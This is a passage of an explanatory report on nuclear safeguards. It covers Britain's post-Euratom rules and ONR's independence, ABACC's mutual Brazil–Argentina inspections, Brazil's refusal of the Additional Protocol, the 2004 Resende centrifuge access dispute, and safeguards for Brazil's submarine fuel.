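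Britain can also change its rules without negotiating with other countries, except where it has international obligations. The changes that took effect in July 2026 removed rules on uranium ore, which Britain does not mine. They also began replacing Euratom's design forms with the IAEA's, as ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) explains. Operators have three years to switch, so some Euratom forms could remain in use until 2029.

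The amendments also corrected deadlines under which an operator could comply with British law and still make the government late in reporting to the IAEA. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) sets out the new timings.

| Event | Britain's deadline to the IAEA | Operator's old deadline to ONR | Operator's new deadline |
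|---|---|---|---|
| Change in plant design | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 23 days |
| Export | At least 10 days before material leaves the last facility | At least 7 days before packing | At least 13 days before packing |
| Import | At least 2 days before unpacking | At least 4 days before unpacking | At least 7 days before unpacking |

The government first proposed giving operators 15 days to report a design change, but relaxed the deadline after they objected. It also extended the period for keeping records from five years to 30, although operators do not have to recover records they have already destroyed.

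Operators have had some complaints about the rules written for British sites. They told DESNZ that accountancy and control plans took a lot of work and that they did not know how much detail ONR expected. Some thought ONR's regulation was disproportionate or inconsistent. ONR had acknowledged that newer inspectors sometimes used its guidance as a checklist instead of applying its principles to each site. Flexible rules depend heavily on inspectors' judgement, which a new inspectorate needs time to develop.

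### The loss of an outside inspectorate

Britain has replaced most of Euratom's functions, but it could not replace its independence from the British government. The European Commission could order the government to act over B30, a storage pond at Sellafield, and take it to court. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can take enforcement action against Sellafield's operator, including prosecution, but has no comparable power over the government, which pays for the clean-up.

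The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is legally separate from the companies it regulates and has its own board. But on 1 August 2026 the government moved sponsorship of ONR, the administrative link between a public body and a ministry, from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). DESNZ promotes new nuclear power and also sponsors the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Sellafield. By contrast, one country in the IAEA's guide moved its safeguards authority away from its energy ministry.

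The move to DESNZ sponsorship makes a conflict of interest more likely when an expensive accounting problem arises at a government-owned site. It does not prove that ONR has lost its independence, because sponsorship does not give DESNZ control over individual inspections. In its 2025/26 report, ONR wrote of the need to "support the government's growth agenda", while promising to maintain rigorous standards.

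The IAEA provides some outside scrutiny and carried out 31 inspections in 2025. It will also inspect a plutonium store at Sellafield once a new plant for treating and repackaging the material starts up, which Britain expects in 2028. This is intended to keep the present quantity of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards as workers move it between stores. However, foreign inspectors no longer make routine checks at British civil sites that the IAEA has not designated.

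The loss of Euratom safeguards poses less of a proliferation risk in Britain than it would elsewhere. Britain already has nuclear weapons and can openly withdraw civil material from safeguards, so it has little reason to divert any in secret. Euratom was more useful there for exposing bad accounts and pressing a government that was slow to pay for improvements.

If a state without nuclear weapons left Euratom, the IAEA would still have the right to verify all of the state's nuclear material, but it would lose a partner that the state did not control. In the earlier example of a sample shared with Euratom, replacing Euratom with a national authority that was certain to conceal its government's diversion would lower the chance of detection from 88.1% to 67.0%. The IAEA could make up the loss by measuring the whole sample itself, but that would double its work.

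## Mutual inspection by Brazil and Argentina through ABACC

Brazil and Argentina get outside scrutiny through mutual inspection, in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, organises the inspections and evaluates the results. The two countries have no institution above them like Euratom, which can press a government because its inspectors work for an institution that no single member state controls.

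ABACC works on top of the national systems of Brazil and Argentina. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, who worked at the agency, warn in *30 years of ABACC* that it is not a joint safeguards authority, because both countries have kept their own. Four parties therefore keep track of nuclear material in each country: the operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA.

| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
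| Inspectors | European Commission officials | Specialists from the two countries' nuclear industries, on temporary missions |
| Operators report to | The Commission | Their national authority, which reports to ABACC |
| Response to a breach | The Commission can punish the operator or take the government to court | ABACC informs the government, which must put the matter right |

### From rivalry to a common system

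In the 1970s and early 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes. Neither would join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. Their agreements with the IAEA covered only particular facilities and supplies, so each could build other plants that no foreign inspector visited.

Brazil and Argentina competed for regional prestige but were not preparing for war with each other. They settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*). Neither renounced nuclear weapons, but their technical experts began to meet informally.

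Elected civilian governments replaced the military in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1985 the two presidents declared at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, that their nuclear programmes were peaceful, and they made further joint declarations in 1986, 1987 and 1988. They also opened the plants most likely to worry the other side. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988.

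A tour of an enrichment plant can show visitors roughly what the plant does, but not how much uranium has passed through it. To establish that, Brazil and Argentina needed compatible accounts and a right to check them. Dunlap reports that a technical working group, set up in the mid-1980s, met monthly, alternating between the two countries, to design a shared system, "a sort of mini-IAEA".

In a November 1990 declaration, the presidents of Brazil and Argentina adopted the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. The declaration also began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The first version of the common system matched the IAEA's older rules for individual facilities. When the two governments decided to accept comprehensive safeguards, their experts rewrote it to fit INFCIRC/153. Brazil and Argentina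 designed their accounting system first and then built their IAEA agreement around it, whereas most countries have a national system because their IAEA agreement requires one.

In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a bilateral agreement at Guadalajara, Mexico, that limited both to peaceful uses of nuclear energy, banned nuclear explosives and created ABACC. It entered into force on 12 December. The next day the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement (INFCIRC/435), which took effect on 4 March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both had accepted comprehensive safeguards before joining the treaty that normally requires them.

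Dunlap interviewed ABACC's two planning directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, in 2014. They named three conditions for the agency's creation: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept strict inspection. Fernández said confidence grew first among engineers and technicians and only later among politicians. Contacts between engineers and technicians are hard to create by treaty. North and South Korea also agreed on mutual inspection in the early 1990s but never carried it out.

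### What the Quadripartite Agreement adds

The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) contains the Quadripartite Agreement and a protocol on cooperation. Much of the text follows INFCIRC/153 but replaces the state system with the common system. ABACC and the IAEA must avoid unnecessary duplication and work together "wherever feasible", but each must reach its own conclusions.

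Brazil and Argentina, like Japan, obtained a promise that the IAEA would treat them no less favourably than states and regional systems with comparable independence and technical effectiveness. The protocol also limits the IAEA's inspection effort on much the same conditions as Euratom's protocol.

ABACC must give the IAEA a report on every inspection it makes under the agreement. ABACC, rather than the government concerned, must also send the IAEA special reports on suspected losses. Having ABACC report losses makes the duty more useful because the inspectors in each country come from the other, as do half of ABACC's senior officials. If Brazil diverted plutonium, it would have to hide the loss from Argentines as well as from the IAEA.

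The Brazilian and Argentine governments are more involved in supervising their arrangement than Euratom's members are in supervising theirs. Government representatives sit on the Liaison Committee with ABACC and the IAEA, whereas only the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates sit on its European counterpart. The ABACC committee still meets regularly. Officials from both countries' foreign ministries and national regulators attended its 24th meeting, which ABACC hosted in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

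### How a joint inspection runs

Well before an inspection, ABACC and the IAEA agree on the general schedule, the measures to use at each facility and who will be present. They held 28 technical meetings in 2024, some with the national authorities, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*.

For a routine inspection of a Brazilian fuel plant, ABACC calls up Argentine inspectors and briefs them at its headquarters. Operations staff tell them which material balance areas they will inspect, what the plant is doing and which discrepancies remain open. Accounting staff give them the inventory from the last inspection, the changes since then and the inventory they should now find. The inspectors also collect their seals, sampling flasks and measuring instruments.

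At the plant, ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint inspection with the IAEA's team. The IAEA keeps its right to make independent measurements, so ABACC does not control what the IAEA can check. The two teams typically start by comparing the operator's records with the country's submitted reports, using auditing software that ABACC developed for both agencies. A joint audit saves the operator from answering the same questions twice, but a fault in the software could mislead both teams.

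The inspectors then count and identify items, weigh some of them and measure others with portable instruments. If they need laboratory samples, the protocol requires both agencies to take them together from the same randomly selected items, unless ABACC needs none. This has the same drawback as Euratom's sampling rule, because the IAEA samples only items that ABACC also samples.

The rule probably does limited harm because it covers only a small part of the checking. In 2024 ABACC took 49 samples of nuclear material but made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments. It has no laboratory of its own and uses laboratories in Brazil and Argentina, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse Brazilian uranium.

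Before leaving, the inspectors check or replace seals and review camera recordings. ABACC and the IAEA share much of this equipment. At the time of the 2024 report, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, so the IAEA may depend on ABACC's hardware at more than half of the positions. To rely on the recordings, the IAEA has to know that nobody has altered the cameras. The two agencies have certified shared cameras together, including by remote connection. Systems at four nuclear power plants send data on the equipment's condition to ABACC's headquarters, so its staff can notice some faults before they cause a gap in the record.

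Back in Rio de Janeiro, the Argentine inspectors write a report with their own conclusions and any unresolved discrepancies. Marzo and colleagues stress that the report has to be detailed because the inspectors return to their ordinary jobs and other people have to follow up. ABACC's permanent staff then make a second evaluation and tell the Brazilian authority the result. If they cannot resolve a discrepancy, it may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat reports to ABACC's governing commission. The IAEA evaluates the inspection separately and can reach a different conclusion.

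### Inspections without notice

ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by April 2025, over 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025) in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. The approach that ABACC and the IAEA agreed for enrichment plants includes unannounced inspections and swipe samples, which inspectors take by wiping surfaces to collect traces of uranium. If someone had enriched uranium beyond the declared level, particles might remain after the product was removed.

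At plants that convert uranium or make fuel, the agencies also carry out random inspections at short notice, which leaves the operator little time to move material or correct false records before the inspectors arrive. Electronic mailboxes serve much the same purpose at some other plants.

Mutual inspection makes surprise inspections harder. For an unannounced visit in Brazil, ABACC has to call inspectors away from their regular jobs in Argentina and get them across the border without anyone warning the plant. An agency with full-time inspectors could more easily disguise such a trip as ordinary work. ABACC can reduce this problem by using inspectors who are already in the country for another mission, but this would limit when it could make surprise visits.

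### Coordination and its limits

The Quadripartite Agreement required two inspectorates to work together but left many practical questions open, such as who would buy a camera and which procedure inspectors would follow when using it. Enrichment plants were particularly difficult because inspectors had to be able to rule out undeclared production, while the governments wanted to protect their technology from foreign visitors. Some of the Brazilian plants were also military installations. Brazil and the IAEA later had a separate dispute over how much of the centrifuges at Resende inspectors could see.

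ABACC and the IAEA eventually agreed on *Guidelines for Coordination of Routine and Ad Hoc Inspection Activities*. Marzo and colleagues call the guidelines a significant improvement, which suggests that cooperation had been unsatisfactory before, though they don't describe any particular dispute. Under the guidelines, the agencies agree on their purchases in advance and have written some forty sets of common procedures for shared equipment. They also have joint procedures for several types of reactor, two fuel plants and the transfer of spent fuel to dry storage.

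The agencies can revise the guidelines when circumstances change. The factors they consider include ABACC's technical effectiveness, its functional independence, and how to divide the cost. ABACC could therefore take on more of the work if it became more capable. This is more flexible than a fixed division of tasks, but ABACC has to keep persuading the IAEA that its work is good enough.

Marzo, ABACC's secretary in 2024, thinks the IAEA has been unwilling to take the next step. In 1999 an expert group convened by the IAEA's Director General proposed ways to use regional systems in planning and evaluating safeguards. Marzo complains that the IAEA's staff ignored those proposals and have never published the standard a regional system must meet to count as effective. The second complaint is fair, because the IAEA has said what it looks at, such as whether a system carries out its own inspections,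 but not how good those inspections must be.

Marzo also points out that Euratom and ABACC states accounted for about 37% of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 2023. These states have many large nuclear facilities, which would be expensive to inspect even without duplication, so one cannot conclude from this figure that the IAEA is wasting money. Estimating any waste would require comparing the cost of inspecting similar plants with and without a regional partner.

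### The inspections of 2024 and 2025

ABACC's annual report breaks down its work in 2024 by country:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of a physical inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
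| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but received more than twice as much inspection effort. Argentine inspectors supplied about 71% of the inspector-days because only Argentines inspect Brazilian facilities. The two countries have equal rights under the system, but the inspection effort each receives depends on which facilities it operates. Brazil had three of the five enrichment plants, while more than half of Argentina's facilities were laboratories, stores and other sites outside the main categories.

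The Brazilian figure also rose because ABACC kept inspectors present almost continuously between April and September, while workers moved spent fuel from the Angra 2 reactor into dry storage. The annual report puts the resulting rise in inspection effort at nearly 40% in one place and 60% in another. These may be different measures, because the report's summary gives 60% for inspection effort and 40% for inspectors' "availability".

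Availability was about 1,200 inspector-days, more than twice the 543 days of inspection effort, presumably because it includes preparation, travel and report-writing. Marzo's estimate that three or four ABACC inspectors are on a mission on an average day supports this, since it equals about 1,100 to 1,460 days a year. The 889 inspector-days ABACC reported for 2020 also included preparation and follow-up, so comparing that figure with 543 would wrongly suggest that inspections had declined.

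For 2025, ABACC lists 119 inspections at 75 facilities, 98 inspectors, 45 cameras and 45 samples. The material under its safeguards grew about 2.7%, from 4,655 to 4,780 significant quantities. In ABACC's first 30 years, the uranium inventory tripled and the plutonium inventory grew fivefold, while the number of permanent officers stayed the same.

### Whether the inspectors are independent

The governments of Brazil and Argentina choose almost everyone in a senior role at ABACC, although Marzo describes it as independent of both. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission, which supervises the secretariat and sets its guidelines. In 2022 each country's members were one foreign ministry official and one official from a national nuclear body. The secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian members, and the posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between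 the countries every year. The governments share the budget equally, which was about $5 million a year when Dunlap wrote.

The even split between Brazilian and Argentine commissioners prevents either country from outvoting the other, but it could also make it hard for the commission to act if, for example, Argentina's commissioners thought that Brazil had hidden material and Brazil's two disagreed. Brazil's commissioners might not be able to keep the matter quiet, because the IAEA receives ABACC's inspection reports and has its own inspectors at most inspections.

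ABACC's inspectors are more exposed to conflicts of interest than Euratom's. Governments nominate them from the nuclear industry, the commission appoints them, and they work for ABACC only during missions. In 2024 ABACC called on 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors and 27 of its 53 Brazilian ones. These 55 inspectors averaged about ten days of inspection each. For the rest of the year they worked for organisations that ABACC inspects or for others in the same industry.

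This arrangement could weaken scrutiny. An engineer may be reluctant to criticize a plant that trades or does research with the engineer's own employer. Inspectors may also be lenient because an Argentine who reports every minor fault in Brazil can expect Brazilian inspectors to do the same in Argentina. And someone who inspects for ten days a year gets less practice than a full-time inspector, although ABACC tries to compensate with training.

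ABACC's defenders reply that a neighbour has a strong reason to inspect carefully. If Brazil secretly built a bomb, Argentina would be among the first countries to feel threatened. An Argentine inspector who helped hide the diversion of nuclear material would be acting against Argentina's security, whereas a Brazilian inspector who hid it would be following the Brazilian government's wishes. Mutual inspection is therefore much better than a purely national system at detecting diversion by either government.

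They also argue that people who run nuclear plants make better inspectors. Fernández told Dunlap that IAEA inspectors may not know a facility's technology in detail, while ABACC's teams do. This knowledge helps when an operator blames a loss on the plant's process. At Apollo, an inspector who had worked on a similar recovery line might have questioned NUMEC's low estimate of its scrap losses much earlier.

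But the same knowledge gives the host more reason to restrict what inspectors see in sensitive areas, because an engineer from a neighbouring enrichment programme could learn more from a glimpse of a centrifuge than a general inspector could. ABACC's best-qualified inspectors may therefore be least able to use their expertise at the plants where diversion would matter most.

The argument from rivalry has also weakened over time. Marzo now writes of a "strategic alliance for the nuclear sector" between the two countries. An alliance makes a bomb programme less likely in either of them, which is the most important result, but it also gives their inspectors less reason to suspect each other. Outsiders cannot tell from ABACC's annual report whether scrutiny has slackened. The report concludes that there was no evidence of non-compliance in 2024. It gives the number of inspections, seals and samples,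 but not how many discrepancies the inspectors found or how they resolved them.

Mutual inspection offers no protection if the two governments cheat together. They could agree to ignore each other's diversions or share a secret programme, and both countries' inspectors would then have an interest in hiding it. Such collusion is unlikely between Brazil and Argentina, but other countries have no reason to assume it isn't happening, and only the IAEA's own measurements can reassure them about the declared material. ABACC also has limited means of finding undeclared material. The Additional Protocol would give the IAEA more means of finding it, but Brazil has resisted the protocol.

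## Brazil, the Additional Protocol and access to the Resende centrifuges

Brazil's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1994, but the country has never accepted an Additional Protocol, which would help the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity. In June 2025, 138 of the 183 states with comprehensive agreements also had a Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Of the 45 without one, only Argentina, Brazil and Iran had built enrichment plants.

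### Brazil's case

The Brazilian government argues that two inspectorates already verify its programme. Brazil (2022) called the combination of ABACC and the IAEA "one of the most robust verification frameworks in existence" in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. It also said that Brazil and Argentina were among the most inspected countries, and that its navy's nuclear plants were the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. Brazil's constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities.

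Brazil links new obligations to disarmament, too. At the next review conference, in May 2026, Brazil (2026) said that non-proliferation could not be pursued in isolation from the disarmament obligations of the nuclear-weapon states. Its 2008 defence strategy had ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

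Brazil insists that the Protocol is voluntary and that the NPT requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This is legally correct, but it leaves open whether the IAEA can learn enough without the Protocol.

### What two inspectorates cannot see

The IAEA's annual conclusions show the limits of Brazil's argument about double inspection. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA (2024) found no indication that any of the 45 states without a Protocol had diverted declared nuclear material. It did not conclude that these states had no undeclared material, a finding it makes only for states with a Protocol. In its 2026 statement, Brazil cited these conclusions as proof that its system worked, and its own summary of them included the word "declared".

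ABACC's website notice *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) likewise presents the Protocol as the means of reaching conclusions about undeclared material.

In the earlier example of a store with 100 items, ten of them falsified, if two honest inspectorates each check a random 20, the chance that both miss all ten is only about 0.9%. But if the government keeps another ten drums in a building that is on nobody's list, neither inspectorate can find them by checking the store, even if it opens every drum there.

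ABACC has one informal advantage, which is that Argentine engineers know Brazil's nuclear industry well. They might hear of an unexplained project or notice that specialists had disappeared from their usual jobs. Such information could be valuable, but obtaining it depends on luck rather than on a right of access.

The IAEA has used another country's Protocol to ask about Brazil. In March 2024 the press reported that France would continue to help Brazil develop nuclear-powered submarines. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency asked France for any information that France's Protocol required it to report. France replied that it had been cooperating with Brazil on the submarines' conventional components since 2008, and that it would continue to report anything its Protocol covered. Because Brazil has no Protocol, the IAEA has no matching declaration from Brazil.

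ABACC is not a substitute for the Protocol, even though the risk that Brazil is hiding anything seems low. There is little sign of concealment, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists no Brazilian stocks of high-enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The Protocol itself does not guarantee that inspectors will find a secret plant, and a state that accepts it may wait years for the IAEA's broader conclusion.

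### Waiting for disarmament

Brazil's complaint about disarmament concerns fairness rather than verification. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) explains that the country joined the NPT in 1998 partly because the Cold War had ended and the treaty's members had agreed on a stronger review process. In Brazil's view, the nuclear powers have not met their disarmament commitments, and it should not have to accept further restrictions while they keep their weapons.

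Brazil's grievance is reasonable, but refusing the Protocol is a poor remedy. Refusal puts little pressure on the United States or Russia, and it gives other countries less assurance about Brazil's nuclear activities, including its neighbours, none of which has nuclear weapons. Other governments have pressed for disarmament and still accepted the Protocol. In 2026 Brazil aligned itself with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that campaigns for disarmament. Four of the other five members (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have accepted the Protocol; Egypt has not.

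### The screens at Resende

Brazil's concern about industrial secrets led to an open dispute in 2004. The government was preparing to start up an enrichment plant at Resende, north-west of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges that the navy had developed and made. IAEA inspectors found that Brazil had concealed parts of the site and its equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. The association later reported that in April Brazilian officials had stopped the inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components and had let them monitor only the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

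Brazil was particularly anxious to hide the bearings that support the spinning part of a centrifuge. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the Brazilian machines used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a significant commercial advantage. The IAEA wanted full visual access to the hall that housed the cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges. Brazil wanted to keep the sensitive parts covered, reportedly because it worried that two hours would not be enough time to cover them before inspectors came in.

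Brazil argued that the IAEA could verify the plant by checking what went in and came out. Such checks can detect some kinds of cheating but not others.

| What the operator might do | How inspectors could notice | Whether they must see the centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Remove declared product | Weigh and sample the uranium entering and leaving | No |
| Enrich beyond the declared level | Take swipe samples, measure gas in the pipes, look for altered connections | No, if they can see the pipes and valves |
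| Process undeclared uranium | Look for extra feed and withdrawal points, compare output with capacity | Partly, since the machines' size and design help to show capacity |

Suppose a plant declares that it has taken in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 71.1 kg of uranium-235. It produces 1,111 kg of uranium enriched to 4% and leaves 8,889 kg of waste at 0.3%. The product contains 44.4 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 26.7 kg, which add up to the 71.1 kg that went in. Inspectors can check these figures without seeing a centrifuge.

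But if the operator secretly ran another 10,000 kg through the same machines, the declared balance would still close. The operator could then feed the undeclared 4% product back in. If this second round left waste at the same enrichment as natural uranium, it would yield about 41 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, containing nearly 37 kg of uranium-235, or about one and a half significant quantities. The second round would take about a third as much enrichment work as the first. Inspectors therefore need to know how the pipes connect the cascades and whether anyone can add or withdraw uranium at an undeclared point.

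Milhollin and Palmer (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, estimated that the plant's announced initial capacity would be enough for five or six warheads a year if Brazil configured it to make weapon-grade uranium. They also expected the outcome of the dispute over access to set a precedent for Iran. The precedent mattered less than they feared. Later disputes with Iran mostly concerned undeclared sites and places that inspectors could not enter, rather than covers on centrifuges.

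### The settlement and ABACC's part in it

By October 2004 Brazil and the IAEA had both softened their positions. EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004) reports that Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, promised to help the inspectors but added that "we shall protect our technology". Brazil proposed to show the pipes and valves while keeping the centrifuges behind panels about two metres high, which it would lower slightly to reveal the tubes. The head of its nuclear energy commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". Inspectors went to see the arrangement on 19 October.

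A second IAEA team visited in mid-November. Campos then announced that the agency had verified the plant's design and that the plant would start up before the end of the year. The IAEA's spokeswoman replied that the agency was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The IAEA soon accepted a deal, which the Arms Control Association's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) described as the end of the dispute. The deal apparently let Brazil keep the bearings in the plant's first module covered.

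This was a sensible compromise if inspectors could follow every pipe that entered or left the screened area, because they can learn far more about misuse from the connections between cascades than from the bearings. The IAEA still could not directly see the parts that would help it estimate how much each machine could enrich or judge where the design came from. It could estimate capacity from the plant's output over time, but an operator can run machines below capacity while inspectors collect data.

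ABACC would have to inspect the plant under whatever approach was adopted. It had worked for years with foreign laboratories on ways to verify enrichment plants without exposing their technology. It could contribute these methods and its experience, but its approval could not replace the IAEA's. Brazilian ministers and officials, not ABACC, announced the offers, and the IAEA decided whether they were good enough.

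The two agencies now treat such inspections as shared work. ABACC reports that in December 2025 they each trained six inspectors in the procedures for Brazilian enrichment plants, partly at Resende. The speakers included staff from the navy's technology centre.

The dispute also weakens the argument that Brazil must refuse the Protocol to protect its secrets. The IAEA asked to see the centrifuges under the agreement Brazil already had, so refusing the Protocol had not prevented the request. The Protocol also allows "managed access", in which a state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' route as long as they can answer their questions. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all have centrifuge plants and a Protocol.

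However, Brazil does have something to lose under the Protocol, which would oblige it to declare where it manufactures centrifuge components and allow the IAEA to ask to visit. Inspectors may learn more about the design from those workshops than from the finished machines at Resende. This is a good reason to negotiate access carefully, but the IAEA also has a reason to visit, because a government building a secret plant would have to make the centrifuges in such workshops.

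### Argentina's position

Argentina had no Protocol in force by mid-2025 either, but it may not share all of Brazil's reasons. It joined the NPT three years before Brazil, and its foreign ministry expected membership to win international confidence and improve access to peaceful nuclear technology, while Brazilian officials saw little advantage in joining. Argentina also sells research reactors abroad, so it has a commercial interest in its reputation among other nuclear suppliers. Unlike Brazil, it is not building a nuclear-powered submarine.

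The Protocol does not require Brazil and Argentina to accept it together, but if Argentina accepted it alone, the IAEA would have wider access there than in Brazil. This would be awkward for a partnership based on equal treatment and would leave Brazil more isolated. ABACC may therefore make it harder for Argentina to accept the Protocol, even though doing so would not impair ABACC's own work.

### The supplier rule of 2011

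The disagreement also affected the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries that agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. When the group tightened its conditions for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology in June 2011, many members wanted to require the Additional Protocol. The group decides by consensus, and Brazil and Argentina were both members, so either could have blocked such a rule.

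Under the compromise, a buyer can qualify by one of two routes. The first requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol. The second requires that, "pending this", the buyer is applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system for accounting and control. The IAEA's Board of Governors must have approved the arrangement. Since Euratom's members already had Protocols, in practice the second route applied only to Brazil and Argentina.

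Brazil can read the rule as recognition that its existing safeguards are equivalent to the Protocol. The suppliers could have excluded Brazil from the most sensitive trade but chose to accept ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement. They also wrote the alternative in general terms rather than as an exception for two named countries. Even critics of Brazil's position can respect ABACC's work. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) described ABACC's arrangements as a "strict model of safeguards inspections".

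The text better supports the other reading, that the suppliers granted a temporary exception, because "pending this" would be pointless if a regional system were already equivalent to a Protocol. The suppliers' decision also covered only who could be eligible to buy. They did not find that ABACC could detect undeclared activity, and any of them could still refuse to sell.

In practice, though, Brazil got most of what it wanted. The rule sets no deadline for accepting the Protocol, and 15 years later the exception had still not led Brazil to accept it. Brazil has little incentive to change because it builds its own centrifuges rather than relying on foreign suppliers.

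### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, makes the question more urgent. It will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium made in Brazil. The NPT does not ban nuclear propulsion, but inspectors cannot routinely board a submarine on patrol to count its fuel.

Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, Brazil may use safeguarded material to propel a submarine or run a prototype reactor if it agrees "special procedures" with the IAEA. It must confirm that this use does not conflict with its earlier safeguards commitments and that the material will not be used for nuclear explosives while the procedures apply. The procedures apply only while the material is used for propulsion. INFCIRC/153 instead refers to the "non-application" of safeguards to such material. Brazil's agreement is stricter on paper, but its practical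 value depends on procedures that Brazil and the IAEA have not yet agreed.

Brazil submitted its first proposal in May 2022, and the IAEA presented its own concept that November. According to the IAEA's 2024 report, the talks are about how to verify the fuel and the land-based prototype without exposing classified technology. The agency has proposed technical measures to protect information about the fuel. In September 2024 the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil tested a procedure for checking the prototype's design while shielding sensitive details, much the same problem they had faced at Resende.

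According to Brazil's 2022 paper, ABACC's role would include keeping records of the total quantity and composition of the uranium used for propulsion. Inspectors could use these records to compare the fuel that comes back with the fuel that went in, but the records could not prove that all of it stayed in the reactor between those two checks.

There should also be a clear rule for when the fuel returns to ordinary safeguards. According to Brazil's paper, spent fuel will go into a pool and later into dry storage, "whereupon" it will return to ordinary safeguards. This could mean that the fuel stays under special procedures while it cools in the pool, even though it is no longer used for propulsion. The IAEA should insist on normal checks as soon as the fuel leaves the reactor, or at least on seals and cameras until ordinary safeguards resume.

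Low-enriched fuel limits the risk but does not remove it. To use it in a weapon, Brazil would have to enrich fresh fuel further or extract plutonium from spent fuel. Brazil says it has no reprocessing capacity and no plans to build any. Diverting the fuel to a weapon would therefore probably require an undeclared plant. The submarine would make declared material harder to monitor, so the IAEA would have more need of the Protocol to look for such a plant.

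Brazil denies that the two issues are linked. In its 2022 paper, it says that Article 13 neither depends on a Protocol nor obliges Brazil to sign one, which is a fair reading of the agreement. Diplomats in Vienna nevertheless thought that approval would almost certainly require one, according to The Rio Times. Their prediction was about politics, since the IAEA's Director General will send any finished arrangement to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", and governments on the Board can decide how much assurance they want before they support it.

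At the IAEA Board of Governors meeting in November 2025, Japan welcomed faster technical talks but called a comprehensive agreement with a Protocol "the current verification standard" (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia supported sending the arrangement to the Board and opposed any parallel negotiations outside the IAEA's secretariat. Australia already has a Protocol, but it has an interest in the precedent because it also plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

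Brazil can point to a more recent case in its favour. In November 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms of a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia very satisfactory, although they did not include the Protocol. But according to Petronotícias' *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita* (2026), the terms allow inspections at two hours' notice only at nuclear facilities. Inspectors cannot determine from quick access to known facilities whether there are others.

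In May 2026 Brazil was still describing its talks with the IAEA and ABACC as regular consultations to develop the special procedures. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The negotiators have less time than this date suggests, because Article 13 also covers the prototype on land, which will need fuel before the submarine does.

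## Inter-Korean inspections and other regional proposals

Brazil and Argentina are still the only two countries that regularly inspect each other's civil nuclear plants. North and South Korea came close to a similar arrangement. On 31 December 1991, 19 days after the agreement that created ABACC took effect, Korean negotiators agreed on the text of a declaration promising mutual inspections. Their governments then argued for a year about what to inspect, and no mutual inspection took place.

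### The clause on agreed sites

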